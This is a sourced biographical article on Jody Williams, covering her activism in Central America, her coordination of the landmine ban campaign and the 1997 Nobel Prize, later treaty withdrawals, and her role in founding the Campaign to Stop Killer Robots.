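# Jody Williams: from the landmine ban to the campaign against killer robots

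## Who is Jody Williams, and what did she do before the landmine campaign?

Jody Williams (born 9 October 1950) is an American campaigner for disarmament and women's rights. She shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that she had coordinated from its start. In 2013 she helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which calls for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

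A landmine is crude compared with a weapon run by artificial intelligence, but both raise the same problem. The soldier who buries a mine does not pick its victim, and nobody looks at the person who steps on it before it explodes. In *Her Name Is Jody Williams*, a review of Williams's memoir, the peace activist Swanson wrote that both weapons can be thought of as killing "without human discretion". The landmine ban is also a precedent for banning AI weapons. Diplomats told Williams at first that a ban on mines would never happen, but five years after the campaign's launch most of the world's governments agreed to one.

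An antipersonnel landmine is a mine that explodes when a person approaches, touches or steps on it. It needs no operator, and it can stay live for decades after the soldiers who laid it have left.

An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human decisions once someone has switched it on. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot watches the target and decides whether to fire. Williams made this distinction at a reading in Vermont in 2013. The local newspaper The Commons reported in *Rights and responsibilities* that she disliked drones but acknowledged that their pilots have to check a target and can choose not to shoot.

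Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. The CCW restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols, including one from the 1990s that bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal. Campaigners against landmines faced this rule in the 1990s, as campaigners against autonomous weapons do now.

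### From Vermont to Washington

Williams grew up in Vermont, first in Poultney and then in Brattleboro, where her family moved so that her deaf older brother could attend a special school. She was a quiet pupil. According to the Vermont news site VTDigger (2022), one of the few times she raised her voice was against bullies who threw stones at her brother. She changed her major five times at the University of Vermont and skipped her 1972 graduation because, as she put it, she did not know what she was graduating from or to.

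By then she had found a cause, but no way to make a living from it. In May 1970, aged nineteen, she joined her first public protest, against the war in Vietnam. In a 2014 interview for the Nobel Prize organisation's podcast (Smith and Brilliant, *Jody Williams*), she said the war had destroyed her belief that the United States acted abroad only for other people's good, and had left her wanting to change American foreign policy from outside the State Department.

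The Nobel Foundation's *Jody Williams* (1998), a short official biography, records that she earned a master's degree in 1976 at Brattleboro's School for International Training, where she studied how to teach Spanish and English to foreigners, and that she then taught English in Mexico, Britain and Washington, D.C. The gap between rich and poor in Mexico shocked her. In Washington she drifted through jobs she disliked, and in February 1981, when she was thirty, a stranger handed her a leaflet as she left one of them. The headline was a question about whether El Salvador was another Vietnam. She told the website Peace Is Sexy in *Jody Williams* that she would have thrown the leaflet away without the word "Vietnam". She went to the meeting it advertised and began to volunteer.

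In 1984 she completed a second master's degree, in international relations, at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington, which trains many American diplomats and officials. She fitted in badly because the school was too conservative for her and she wanted to work with people in Central America more than theorise about them.

### Two wars and American policy

El Salvador's war grew out of decades of military rule. In October 1979 a group of junior officers and civilian politicians overthrew the president, but political murders continued. *El Pulgarcito*, a history published by Marine Corps University, reports that a gunman shot Archbishop Óscar Romero dead at mass in March 1980, and that a church legal-aid office attributed 480 killings the following month to death squads, gangs that murdered suspected opponents of the regime. Left-wing guerrillas fought the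 government until 1992. More than 75,000 Salvadorans died, most of them killed by the army and the death squads.

The United States paid for much of the government's side of this war. Washington feared a second left-wing revolution in the region, and supporters of the aid argued that the money made the Salvadoran state more humane. According to the Congressional Record (1987), President José Napoleón Duarte told visiting members of Congress that American money had helped stabilise the country and train the army in human rights, and that he badly needed $400 million in economic and military aid. The aid included mines. Landmine Monitor's *El Salvador*, a country profile by the ICBL's research arm, cites State Department figures for 1982 to 1990: 4,410 M14s, small blast mines set off by a footstep, and 47,244 M18A1 Claymores, which spray steel balls in one direction and which a soldier can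 also fire by hand.

In Nicaragua the sides were reversed. The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, had overthrown the dictator Anastasio Somoza in 1979, and the Reagan administration backed the contras, armed rebels trying to bring down the new government. TIME's *Central America* described a contra attack on the port of Corinto that set eight oil tanks alight. The fires burned for nearly three days, and some 25,000 people had to leave the town. Neighbouring Honduras served as a base. AFSC's *Militarization Central America and the US Role* (1987), a study by a Quaker organisation, described how the administration kept looking for ways to support the contras after Congress had prohibited it, and how construction for military exercises in Honduras had turned into a continuous American presence.

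### Delegations, surgery and artificial limbs

From 1984 to 1986 Williams was co-coordinator of the Nicaragua-Honduras Education Project and led fact-finding delegations to the region. Many groups ran such trips in those years. *Harvard and Nicaragua*, in The Harvard Crimson, describes trips organised by a different group. University teachers paid their own way, spent five days each in Nicaragua, El Salvador and Honduras, and interviewed both supporters and opponents of the governments. One law professor told the paper that the trips were meant to involve Americans with some influence, who would then become "more vocal" at home.

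The administration and its allies disapproved of all this. Peace History's *The Politics of Transnational Solidarity* quotes an official description of the Americans most likely to fall for Sandinista propaganda, among them "naïve idealists who believe in any movement that calls itself revolutionary". The conservative Heritage Foundation charged that American groups working on the region condemned abuses in El Salvador and almost entirely ignored those in Nicaragua. Williams has never claimed to have been neutral. She wanted to change what her own government did, which is a reason to look hardest at the forces it funded. That doesn't excuse showing visitors half the picture, but the record doesn't show whether her delegations did so. The other side planned tours too. In a 1980s paper made public by the Reagan Library (2025), a group called the Friends of the Democratic Center in Central America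 proposed study tours of the region for six groups of American opinion leaders. It wanted to teach Americans about the spread of democracy there, and complained that well-financed public education programmes were feeding a misconception.

In 1986 Williams became deputy director of Medical Aid for El Salvador, a Los Angeles charity whose best-known supporter was the television actor Ed Asner. Much of its work was relief, such as helping to get donated hospital supplies to victims of the October 1986 earthquake. Its more ambitious Children's Project, run jointly with the Archdiocese of San Salvador, brought twelve wounded children to hospitals across the United States in 1987 for surgery they could not get at home. This cost about $10,000 a child, the Los Angeles Times reported in *L.A. Opens New Vistas for Salvador War Victim, 13* (1987); two airlines donated the flights and the hospitals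 charged nothing. One of the twelve was Anibal, thirteen, from the village of Arcatao. Seven years earlier, soldiers had opened fire on his family, killing his father and wounding Anibal in the head and both arms. A surgeon in East Los Angeles transferred a tendon so that he could open his fingers, and told the paper afterwards that Anibal would never be "completely normal" but would be much better than before.

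William Arroyo, a Los Angeles child psychiatrist, travelled with the delegation that Williams led to fetch the children. His *Reflections on My Early Career* (Arroyo, 2020) gives the closest account of her work in these years. The American embassy in San Salvador opposed the plan. After two days of meetings, it required that the treatment be unavailable in El Salvador and that its own doctors approve. So the team drove to a refugee camp in rebel territory, passed three security checks (the guerrillas', an international one and the Catholic diocese's) and examined the children, most of whom had shrapnel wounds. The embassy doctors relented over dinner. The embassy then objected to letting a parent travel with each child, but dropped its objection once the parents proved they would return home.

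When the children landed in Los Angeles, Williams was holding a press conference about the war and American support for the regime. Press conferences also took place in eleven other cities as the rest of the children arrived for treatment. The relief work was also political, and it drew the CIA's attention. Arroyo writes that a document the agency declassified 25 years later listed Medical Aid for El Salvador as a group that supported the guerrillas and discouraged Congress from funding the Salvadoran government. Arroyo gives no evidence that the group supported the guerrillas, but the claim about Congress fits Williams's press conference fairly well.

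Over time, her main task became raising money for artificial limbs and delivering them to children who had lost arms and legs to mines. She helped thousands of children this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Off a Dirt Road, U.S. Honoree Leads Drive for Global Treaty* (1997). James McGovern, who met Williams in El Salvador as a congressional aide and later nominated her for the Nobel Prize, remembered children queuing outside hospitals as far as the eye could see. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, her deputy in the landmine campaign and later her husband, told the newspaper that this experience had fixed her attention on mines. Both men were allies speaking on the day of her Nobel Prize, however, and in Williams's own account she left El Salvador worn out, with no plan to seek a landmine ban.

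### The memoir as a source

*My Name Is Jody Williams* (Williams, 2013), her memoir, is the fullest account of these years. It runs from her childhood to the end of 1997, and three of its eleven chapters deal with the leaflet, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The book is unusually frank for a Nobel laureate. Williams writes about her brother's violence and mental illness, her failed first marriage, and her rape in El Salvador by a member of a death squad, which she had kept to herself for almost two decades. A television host on C-SPAN asked why anybody would want to know such things about a peace prize winner.

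She answered that the public turns people like Martin Luther King into saints and then concludes that no ordinary person could do what they did. She told Weaver, the editor of the University of Vermont's magazine, that she wanted readers to see someone who had made good and bad choices like everyone else. As for the assault, she wrote that women "didn't have to let horrible experiences ruin their lives".

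Reviewers liked the book. In *Get Off Your Ass and Change the World*, published in the Austin Chronicle, Cape (2013) praised its honesty and humour, and Swanson called it "a remarkable story by a remarkable person". Kirkus Reviews' *My Name Is Jody Williams* described it as proof that "a single person can make a great difference". Williams believes nearly the opposite. A year later she told Smith that the idea of one person changing the world was a harmful myth because it leaves everyone else feeling powerless. None of these reviewers checked her story against other records, and Foreword Reviews' *My Name Is Jody Williams* misstates the central episode by describing her as still of college age when she takes the leaflet.

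Williams kept journals, but she told Cape that most of the memoir came from memory, and she was writing about events 25 to 30 years in the past. She also wrote to persuade readers to become activists, and memoirs written for that purpose tend to make turning points seem sharper than they were. Newspaper reports from 1987 and Arroyo's recollections support her account of the public side of the El Salvador work. Both describe the same twelve-child project, and Arroyo says Williams led it. The evidence for the leaflet, the threats and her dealings with other activists is mostly her own account.

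### What she took from the work

Her word is also the only evidence for what these jobs taught her. The lesson she stresses most came from a failed attempt to get American groups to coordinate their work on the wars in Central America. There were dozens of these groups, each working on its own country or project. Williams told Smith she already sensed that they could do more together, but her attempt "just went nowhere". Asked why organisations with the same goal so often refuse to cooperate, she blamed "ego and turf", explaining that a group that has spent years building its position fears losing something by joining a coalition.

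She also found out what she was good at. She was petrified before her first public speech and still calls herself an introvert, but she learned to talk to an audience without a script and came to count speaking among her few real skills, along with writing and building coalitions. She decided to avoid managing staff, telling Weaver, "I suck at it, frankly." In Central America she worked alongside nuns and priests whose faith had led them to take the side of the poor, a kind of Catholicism she had never met in the church she left at seventeen. She told The Commons that over the years she had used reasoning, humour, fear and shame to move people, and that the hard part was knowing when to use each.

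After eleven years of this she was, in her words, "hideously burned out" and thinking of getting what she called a straight job. Then, in 1991, a Vietnam veterans' foundation and a German medical relief organisation asked her to try to bring non-governmental organisations together to ban landmines.

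## How did the landmine campaign win a treaty, and what was her part in it?

The veterans' group was the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, whose president, Bobby Muller, was a former Marine lieutenant paralysed from the waist down by a bullet in 1969. Peristerakis, in *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines* (2019), names Thomas Gebauer of the German organisation Medico International as the other person who approached Williams. The subject appealed to her because, as she said in POV's *Anti-Landmines Nobel Laureate*, an interview for an American documentary series, a campaigner could keep strictly to the humanitarian problem or use mines as a "prism" for talking about the laws of war in general.

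Three people held the first meeting on the Sunday of Thanksgiving weekend in 1991. According to the Skoll Foundation's biography of Williams, the campaign had two organisations and one employee, Williams herself, in early 1992. That October, six organisations issued a joint call for a ban and formed the ICBL. The six were Muller's foundation, Medico International, Handicap International from France, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights from the United States.

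By the end of 1997 the coalition had about 1,000 member organisations in 60 countries. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A campaign to sweep away danger* lists Oxfam and Doctors Without Borders among them, as well as the Mozambican Association of Women Lawyers and a Zen centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### One demand, and the evidence for it

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already tried to regulate how armies used mines. It resulted from the International Committee of the Red Cross's push in the late 1970s for governments to restrict or eliminate weapons that caused excessive or indiscriminate harm. In her Nobel lecture, reproduced in RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*, Williams said the CCW failed because it left commanders to judge in the middle of a battle whether the law applied, and people trying to save their own lives will use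 whatever they have.

The campaign asked for an end to all use, production, trade and stockpiling of landmines. Williams granted that laying a mine might be justifiable for the day of the battle, or even for two months. But the mine, which she called the "eternal sentry", is still there after the peace agreement, when a grandmother collecting firewood may step on it. If she is right, better rules for soldiers can't solve the problem, because most of the harm comes after the soldiers have gone.

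The campaign's evidence came from organisations that worked among the victims. Physicians for Human Rights (2017) traces the effort back to a trip its staff made to Cambodia with Human Rights Watch. Their report, *Land Mines in Cambodia: The Coward's War*, found that mines had injured one in every 236 Cambodians. In 1995 Williams and Shawn Roberts published *After the Guns Fall Silent*, a book on the social and economic damage mines had done in four countries. Studies of lost farmland and stranded refugees gave development and refugee agencies their own reasons to join the campaign, which medical findings alone would not have done.

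Some of the campaign's numbers were much weaker. Muller told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that 100 million mines were in the ground. In her lecture, Williams said Afghanistan had perhaps nine million, then cited an American military figure of up to 30 million scattered there during the Soviet war. In a later interview with Williams and other campaigners, the Stanley Center put the world total at more than 50 million. Mine clearance could not explain the drop from 100 million, so these totals were little better than guesses. Counts of injured people were more reliable, and they were enough to make the case for a ban.

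### A coalition without an office

In her essay *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999), Williams wrote that the campaign had deliberately gone without a secretariat or central office. Members met regularly to agree on a strategy and a list of achievable next steps, then each organisation did what suited its own country and expertise. With no headquarters to do the work for them, members had to be active. This structure also addressed the "ego and turf" that had defeated her in the 1980s, because organisations kept their independence when they joined.

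The ICBL was a loose coalition, and Williams's main job was to keep its members informed. Journalists later credited the campaign's success to email, but Williams called this a mythology. In the early years she relied on the telephone and the fax machine, partly because faxes were still exciting and people answered them faster than letters. The switch to email wasn't complete until well into 1996. Members exchanged news constantly, so the ICBL often knew of a government's change of policy before other governments did, and diplomats came to it for information. Williams dealt with the diplomats mostly face to face.

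The campaign also introduced survivors to the public and diplomats. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian maimed by a mine, accepted the ICBL's half of the Nobel Prize with Rae McGrath of the Mines Advisory Group.

### From Geneva to Ottawa to Oslo

The first chance to change the law came in 1995 and 1996, when the members of the CCW met to review the convention. Because of the consensus rule, the talks ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter restrictions but no ban. But that spring the campaign had asked governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet separately. The first of these Geneva meetings were tentative, and some campaigners feared that the governments would hijack the process to weaken it. At the third, Canada offered to host a conference in the autumn.

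Fifty governments took part in a meeting in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24 sent observers. They had come to sign a declaration of intent and agree on a plan of action. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, used his closing remarks to invite them back in a year to sign a treaty. Campaigners cheered while the diplomats sat in silence. Even the truly pro-ban states were "horrified", according to Williams, because they had just publicly declared that they wanted a ban and couldn't easily explain why they wouldn't negotiate one.

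Austria wrote the draft, and governments worked on it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. In September 1997, 89 countries spent three weeks in Oslo completing the text, with campaigners present. This time no single state had a veto. The United States pressed for changes to suit its policy, but the conference rejected them. Williams thought the final treaty was stronger than the draft, which rarely happens in arms negotiations. According to Peristerakis, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December.

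Williams argued that a consensus rule would "inevitably" have produced a gutted treaty. The Geneva talks are good evidence for this, since governments bound to consensus failed to agree on a ban there, and sixteen months later many of the same governments adopted one in Oslo. Voting also had a drawback, because a state that loses a vote can refuse to sign, and several of the largest military powers did.

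The treaty gave members four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their mined land. Williams listed its gaps in the same lecture. Governments could keep some mines for training and fit antivehicle mines with devices that explode when somebody tampers with them. The treaty also did not apply directly to rebel groups. It became binding on 1 March 1999, after forty countries ratified it.

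### Who deserves the credit?

The Nobel Committee announced the prize on 10 October 1997, between the Oslo talks and the signing, and split it equally between the ICBL and Williams. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1997) credited both with turning a ban "from a vision to a feasible reality" and said the committee hoped the award would win the Ottawa process wider support. It didn't explain why one person should receive as large a share as a thousand organisations. The committee's chair, Sejersted, came closest to explaining this in his speech at the ceremony, *I humanitetens og fredens tjeneste* (1997), when he welcomed the campaign's representatives and then singled out Williams "more than anyone else".

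Muller disagreed. He had quietly fired her just before her birthday on 9 October, VTDigger reports, drawing on newspaper accounts from the time. "I'm her boss — she works for me," he said, and he told several campaigners that she was "getting too big for her britches". She couldn't believe he was doing this when the treaty was so close. Reporters never settled whether the quarrel was about personality or policy. VTDigger's own view is that powerful men were objecting to an outspoken woman, and Muller's choice of words supports it. But the arrangement was also awkward because Williams spoke for the whole coalition while drawing her salary from one member, and having that member as her boss made less sense as the campaign became better known.

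The other members sided with Williams. They made her an ambassador for the campaign and accepted her offer to pay herself from her prize money. She stayed on as coordinator until February 1998.

Other people have strong claims to credit too. Muller and Gebauer had the idea of a coalition and recruited Williams to organise it. Axworthy took the largest diplomatic risk, and Austria supplied the text. The Independent credited Diana, Princess of Wales, with a "key role" in the campaign's success, but TIME's *Nobel boost for land mine ban* argued that the credit belonged to Williams. Williams herself wrote that the treaty would have remained a "utopian dream" without committed governments, and that Canada could never have taken its step without the campaign's pressure. At her old high school in 2022 she said, "Nobody changes the world alone," and shared the credit with 1,300 organisations.

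She is right about that, but her modesty can hide what she contributed as coordinator. A campaign with no headquarters could easily have split into a thousand separate ones, and she did more than anyone else to keep it to one demand for six years. Half of the prize still seems generous, given that researchers, deminers and survivors did much of the work that made the demand credible.

### Korea and the military objection

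The main argument against the ban was that mines save soldiers' lives and prevent wars. A minefield slows an attacking army and makes its route easier to predict, and an enemy who expects heavy losses may not attack. The usual example was the border between North and South Korea. A professor at the US Naval War College wrote in a newspaper column that mines there "help to deter war", and called Williams an "aging flower child" who was indifferent to the welfare of her own countrymen. President Clinton had championed a ban early on, but his government didn't join the treaty because of Korea. He didn't congratulate Williams on the prize, and she called him "a weenie" in a remark she believed was off the record.

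Williams argued in South Korea that the country did not need mines for its security, according to the Swiss publisher rüffer & rub. The campaign had allies with military experience, including Robert Gard, a retired American general who worked with Muller's foundation. In The Christian Science Monitor's *After the Nobel Peace Prize*, a former soldier in the campaign said that the military exists to protect civil society and that many serving and former soldiers agreed with the ban.

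Her reply has hardened. In 1997 she accepted that a mine could be useful in battle but argued that the later harm to civilians was too great. In June 2025 she said in the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* (2025) that landmines "do not stop an invasion or influence the outcome of a war". Her older argument is better, because mines can help an army just by delaying an invasion until reinforcements arrive, and Williams offered no evidence that they fail to do this. The treaty still allows antivehicle mines, so the question is whether antipersonnel mines add enough to these to justify the civilian deaths.

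American officials' other answer to the "eternal sentry" is a mine that destroys or deactivates itself after a set time. If these mines work reliably, they remove most of the danger to people who return after a war, but they don't protect a civilian who walks into the minefield while they are still active.

### What the treaty changed

The best evidence of the treaty's effect is the 46 million stockpiled mines that members had destroyed by 2012, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2012). Landmine Monitor (2025) reported that 31 member countries had finished clearing their land, but that members had missed their goal of a mine-free world by 2025.

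Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Peristerakis cites an estimate, not a count, of more than 20,000 deaths a year in the 1990s. In 2012 the ICBL said that yearly victims had fallen from over 12,000 to just over 4,000. This is a large improvement even if the older number is rough, but the end of several wars and spending on clearance must also have contributed.

The trend has since reversed. Landmine Monitor's 2026 report, published on 24 November, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other explosives left over from war. That was 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from MAG, formerly the Mines Advisory Group. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

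Myanmar and Syria had half of the casualties. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives 1,891 for Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 for Syria, where civilians have been returning to mined land since the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar has never joined the treaty, so its casualties are better evidence of the treaty's reach than of whether it works for members. The story also lists armed groups in a dozen countries that laid new mines, the gap Williams pointed out in 1997.

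### The withdrawals

The treaty had 166 members at its peak in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Boris Yeltsin announced on the day of the 1997 prize that Russia would sign, but it never did.

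All five departing governments cited the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia has laid mines there on a large scale, and these governments do not want to renounce a weapon that a likely attacker uses freely. Each country borders Russia or is near it, so the fear is plausible. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) replies that the governments are putting their own civilians at risk, and that local authorities in Finland and Poland still receive requests to clear explosives from the Second World War. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines by 2016. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that Finland, Poland and Lithuania planned to start making new ones.

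Williams tried to stop the withdrawals. She drafted an appeal, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2025), and 100 Nobel laureates had signed it when the ICBL published it on 17 June 2025. The laureates warned that mines do far more harm than any wartime benefit could justify, and that leaving the treaty would weaken a rule that protects civilians everywhere. They also criticised Russia and the United States, and regretted the Trump administration's suspension of funding for mine clearance.

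Only 19 of the signatories were peace laureates. The laureates in medicine, physics and chemistry outnumbered them and had no special knowledge of how to defend a border. Lech Wałęsa, a former president of Poland, and Oleksandra Matviichuk, a Ukrainian human rights lawyer, were harder to dismiss. The appeal did not change any government's decision, and ten days later the three Baltic states submitted their notices of withdrawal.

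Ukraine's position is stranger because it is a member at war. Under Article 20, a country that is fighting when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out must stay in the treaty until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty, which the text does not provide for. The other members rejected this at their Geneva meeting that December. Ukraine had already used antipersonnel mines, and in late 2024 the United States had agreed to supply more. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) describes the cover photograph of that year's Landmine Monitor, which shows survivors protesting against the American transfer at a treaty conference in Cambodia.

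Until that transfer, the United States had long behaved largely like a treaty member, although it never joined. Abramson notes that it had made no new antipersonnel mines, had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had given more money than any other country to clear them. In 2022 President Biden limited their use to the Korean peninsula. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled that policy and ordered a new one without geographic limits, under which regional commanders will decide when and where to use self-deactivating mines.

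## How did she come to campaign against autonomous weapons?

Williams remained an ambassador for the ICBL after she stopped running it, and from 1999 to 2004 she was senior editor of the thousand-page annual Landmine Monitor, according to the ICBL's short biography, *Ms. Jody Williams*. By 2014 she was doing little for the campaign beyond appearing at events. She told Smith she hoped the campaign would have nothing left to do by the treaty's next five-yearly review. The ban looked secure then, more than a decade before five European members left the treaty.

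The prize had brought her other work. In early 2007 she led a mission on the war in Darfur for the UN Human Rights Council and presented its report. But she spent most of her time on an organisation she had started with other laureates.

### The Nobel Women's Initiative

In January 2006 Jody Williams and five other women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize launched the Nobel Women's Initiative. They wanted to use the prestige of the prize to help women's groups working for peace, justice and equality. The other founders were Shirin Ebadi of Iran, Wangari Maathai of Kenya, Rigoberta Menchú Tum of Guatemala, and Betty Williams and Mairead Corrigan Maguire of Northern Ireland. Aung San Suu Kyi, the only other living woman with the prize, was under house arrest in Burma.

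In a 2015 Democracy Now! interview, *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Williams credited Ebadi with the idea. Hanel (2016) wrote that Williams approached the other laureates and persuaded them to pool their influence. Both accounts can be true. The landmine campaign began in much the same way, with other people having the idea and Williams doing the recruiting.

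Much of the organisation's work is taking laureates to meet women's groups and helping those groups reach officials and journalists. *Highlights of our Work*, from the Nobel Women's Initiative, lists delegations to the border between Bangladesh and Burma in 2018, to Poland and Ukraine in 2022, and to Jordan and the occupied Palestinian territory in 2025. A mentoring programme called Sister to Sister has run since 2012, and at least two of its graduates have joined the organisation's board.

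One of the Initiative's campaigns, Stop Rape, aims to end rape and other sexual violence in war. In 2014 the Initiative took a group of mostly American women to the Democratic Republic of Congo to meet organisations working on the problem. Its staff then went to Nairobi to prepare African partners for a summit that the British foreign secretary, William Hague, was about to host in London. Williams thought this a harder cause than landmines because so many people accept violence against women. She also thought progress against rape in war would give campaigners leverage against it in peacetime.

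It is difficult to tell what the Initiative has achieved. Williams told Smith that donors' demands for measurable results made her ill, and that her own measure was the thank-you emails from women's groups the laureates had supported. Those emails are good evidence that the groups value the help, but not that it has prevented any violence or changed a government's policy.

Williams chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative for years but no longer does. Her official biography on its website still describes her as chair "to this day", and a 2025 biography from Iowa State University repeats the claim. But the Initiative reorganised in 2022, with a new board under Aruna Rao, a specialist in gender equality, and a separate role for the laureates as public advocates. By 2025 the chair was Roberta Clarke, whose *Letter from the Chair* described the board's work that year. The Initiative's *Acknowledgements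 and Gratitude* lists seven board members, none of them Williams. She remains one of the laureates.

### Houston and human security

In 2003 the University of Houston made Williams a visiting professor in its Graduate College of Social Work, and in 2007 it appointed her Sam and Cele Keeper Endowed Professor in Peace and Social Justice. The dean, Ira Colby, wanted social workers to think about world affairs because their clients in Houston could come from anywhere. A 2011 university profile describes a course called Social Justice that she taught each autumn to about thirty students, partly over Skype from her home in Vermont. The students planned their own projects and argued about what peace and justice meant. The Nobel Women's Initiative had an office in the same building for a time, and the Anglican Church of Canada's *Nobel Women's Initiative* gives the address.

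Williams appears to have kept the title of Keeper Professor, which both the university's page and her official biography still list. But the university's page is poor evidence that she still teaches, because it describes a book due in March 2008 as forthcoming.

These jobs are connected by the idea of human security, which measures security by people's safety and needs instead of the military strength of states. In the Houston profile, Williams defined it as "freedom from want and freedom from fear", which people reach when their basic needs are met. She wants it to take precedence over national security. In Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she argued that governments should spend money on making people secure instead of "arming our country to the teeth".

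Applied to weapons, human security means starting with the people they hurt. Williams told Democracy Now! that campaigners weigh the number of people a weapon kills over time against its military use, and do not leave the choice to soldiers and politicians. She had used the same reasoning about landmines, which stay active after a peace agreement. It also explains why she has worked on landmines, rape in war and robots. Human security gives less guidance when the main threat to people is an invading army, because their safety then depends partly on military strength. Williams has continued to argue for it even in that situation, and in April 2026 the Kyiv Security Forum reported her call for an international system centred on human security.

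### From drones to killer robots

Her interest in autonomous weapons grew out of anger about drones. In *Borderless Battlefield*, an article for the International Journal of Intelligence Ethics, Williams (2011) criticised the American programme of killing suspected terrorists with drones. Most of the article is about the CIA, which had carried out 222 reported drone strikes in Pakistan by January 2011, kept its list of targets secret and used civilian contractors. She argued that drone killings outside a war zone broke international law.

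Only about three pages deal with weapons that would need no pilot. Williams quoted Edward Barrett, an ethics professor at the US Naval Academy, who had told Congress that cheap and less visible weapons could encourage unjust wars. Barrett proposed informing and monitoring the officials who decide on the use of force. Williams replied that this didn't go far enough for fully autonomous weapons, which "should be banned outright". She had little evidence beyond forecasts by officers, researchers and defence contractors, and she opened with *The Terminator*, one of her favourite films.

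Three years later she told Smith how the research had affected her. She had learned that drones would soon look like the Model T Ford of robotic weapons, an early model that later ones would far surpass. In her kitchen, she had told her husband, Steve Goose, that weapons able to choose whom to kill scared her more than nuclear weapons. This startled her, because as a child she had practised hiding under her school desk from a nuclear attack and had wanted her family to build a bomb shelter. The article contains the same comparison with the Model T, which supports her account of when and how she met the issue, but the evidence for the kitchen conversation is her own account.

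Williams was an early opponent of autonomous weapons, but not the only one. A Dutch peace organisation, IKV Pax Christi, published a report on drones and robots in May 2011, a month after her article. A British group, Article 36, called for a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012. The roboticist Noel Sharkey chaired a committee of experts that wanted arms control for robots. Williams told Smith that some organisations had made statements on their own but nobody was bringing them together, and she set out to convince Goose that they should.

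### The landmine campaigners regroup

Goose ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch, one of the six groups that founded the ICBL. In October 2012 the organisation invited about a dozen activists to discuss autonomous weapons. Representatives of seven groups met in New York on 19 October and agreed to create the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton* that they had no money, staff or website, and that commentators made fun of the name. Government officials and serving military officers were friendlier. Some asked where the campaign had been, because they had been expecting one.

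A month later Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, the first in-depth report on fully autonomous weapons by a non-governmental organisation. Its author, the lawyer Bonnie Docherty, worked for both institutions and had campaigned against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. *Losing Humanity* warned that fully autonomous weapons would endanger civilians, violate the laws of war and make it unclear who should be held responsible for a war crime. It called for a treaty and national laws to ban them before anyone built one.

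Williams immediately backed the report publicly. She and Goose discussed it in Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*, where Goose said that most roboticists expected such weapons in ten to thirty years, though some thought crude versions might arrive much sooner. Both were careful to distinguish these weapons from drones. Williams said the campaign she had in mind would be very similar to the one against landmines, with a steering committee and friendly governments as partners.

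The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, the day after sixty people from 33 organisations met to plan their strategy. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) sets out their demand for a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Campaigners took a "friendly killer robot" to Parliament. Sharkey told reporters that the weapons were computer-directed systems that could find and attack targets after launch, not self-willed machines like the Terminator, which was a more useful description than the one in Williams's article two years earlier.

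Many of the people in the new campaign came from the earlier ones. Its coordinator was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she was Williams's assistant at the ICBL in 1996 and 1997, then set up and coordinated the Landmine Monitor's research. Human Rights Watch's *Stephen Goose* credits Goose with creating the Monitor and lists his work on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Williams, Goose and Wareham had edited a book together, *Banning Landmines* (2008). The nine organisations on the new steering committee included Mines Action Canada and a Japanese aid group that had helped persuade Japan to join the Mine Ban Treaty.

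The campaigners also reused their method, making one simple demand, letting each organisation work in its own country, and looking for governments willing to lead. But they had no survivors to introduce to diplomats and no injuries to count, which had been the campaign's best evidence in the 1990s. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada tried to turn this into an argument, saying that the lesson of landmines was to act before there was a global crisis. The ban on blinding lasers was a better precedent for acting early than the mine treaty, because governments agreed to it before armies had come to rely on the weapon. Williams told Smith that another difference was money, since landmines were old and cheap, while the companies developing robotic weapons stood to earn billions.

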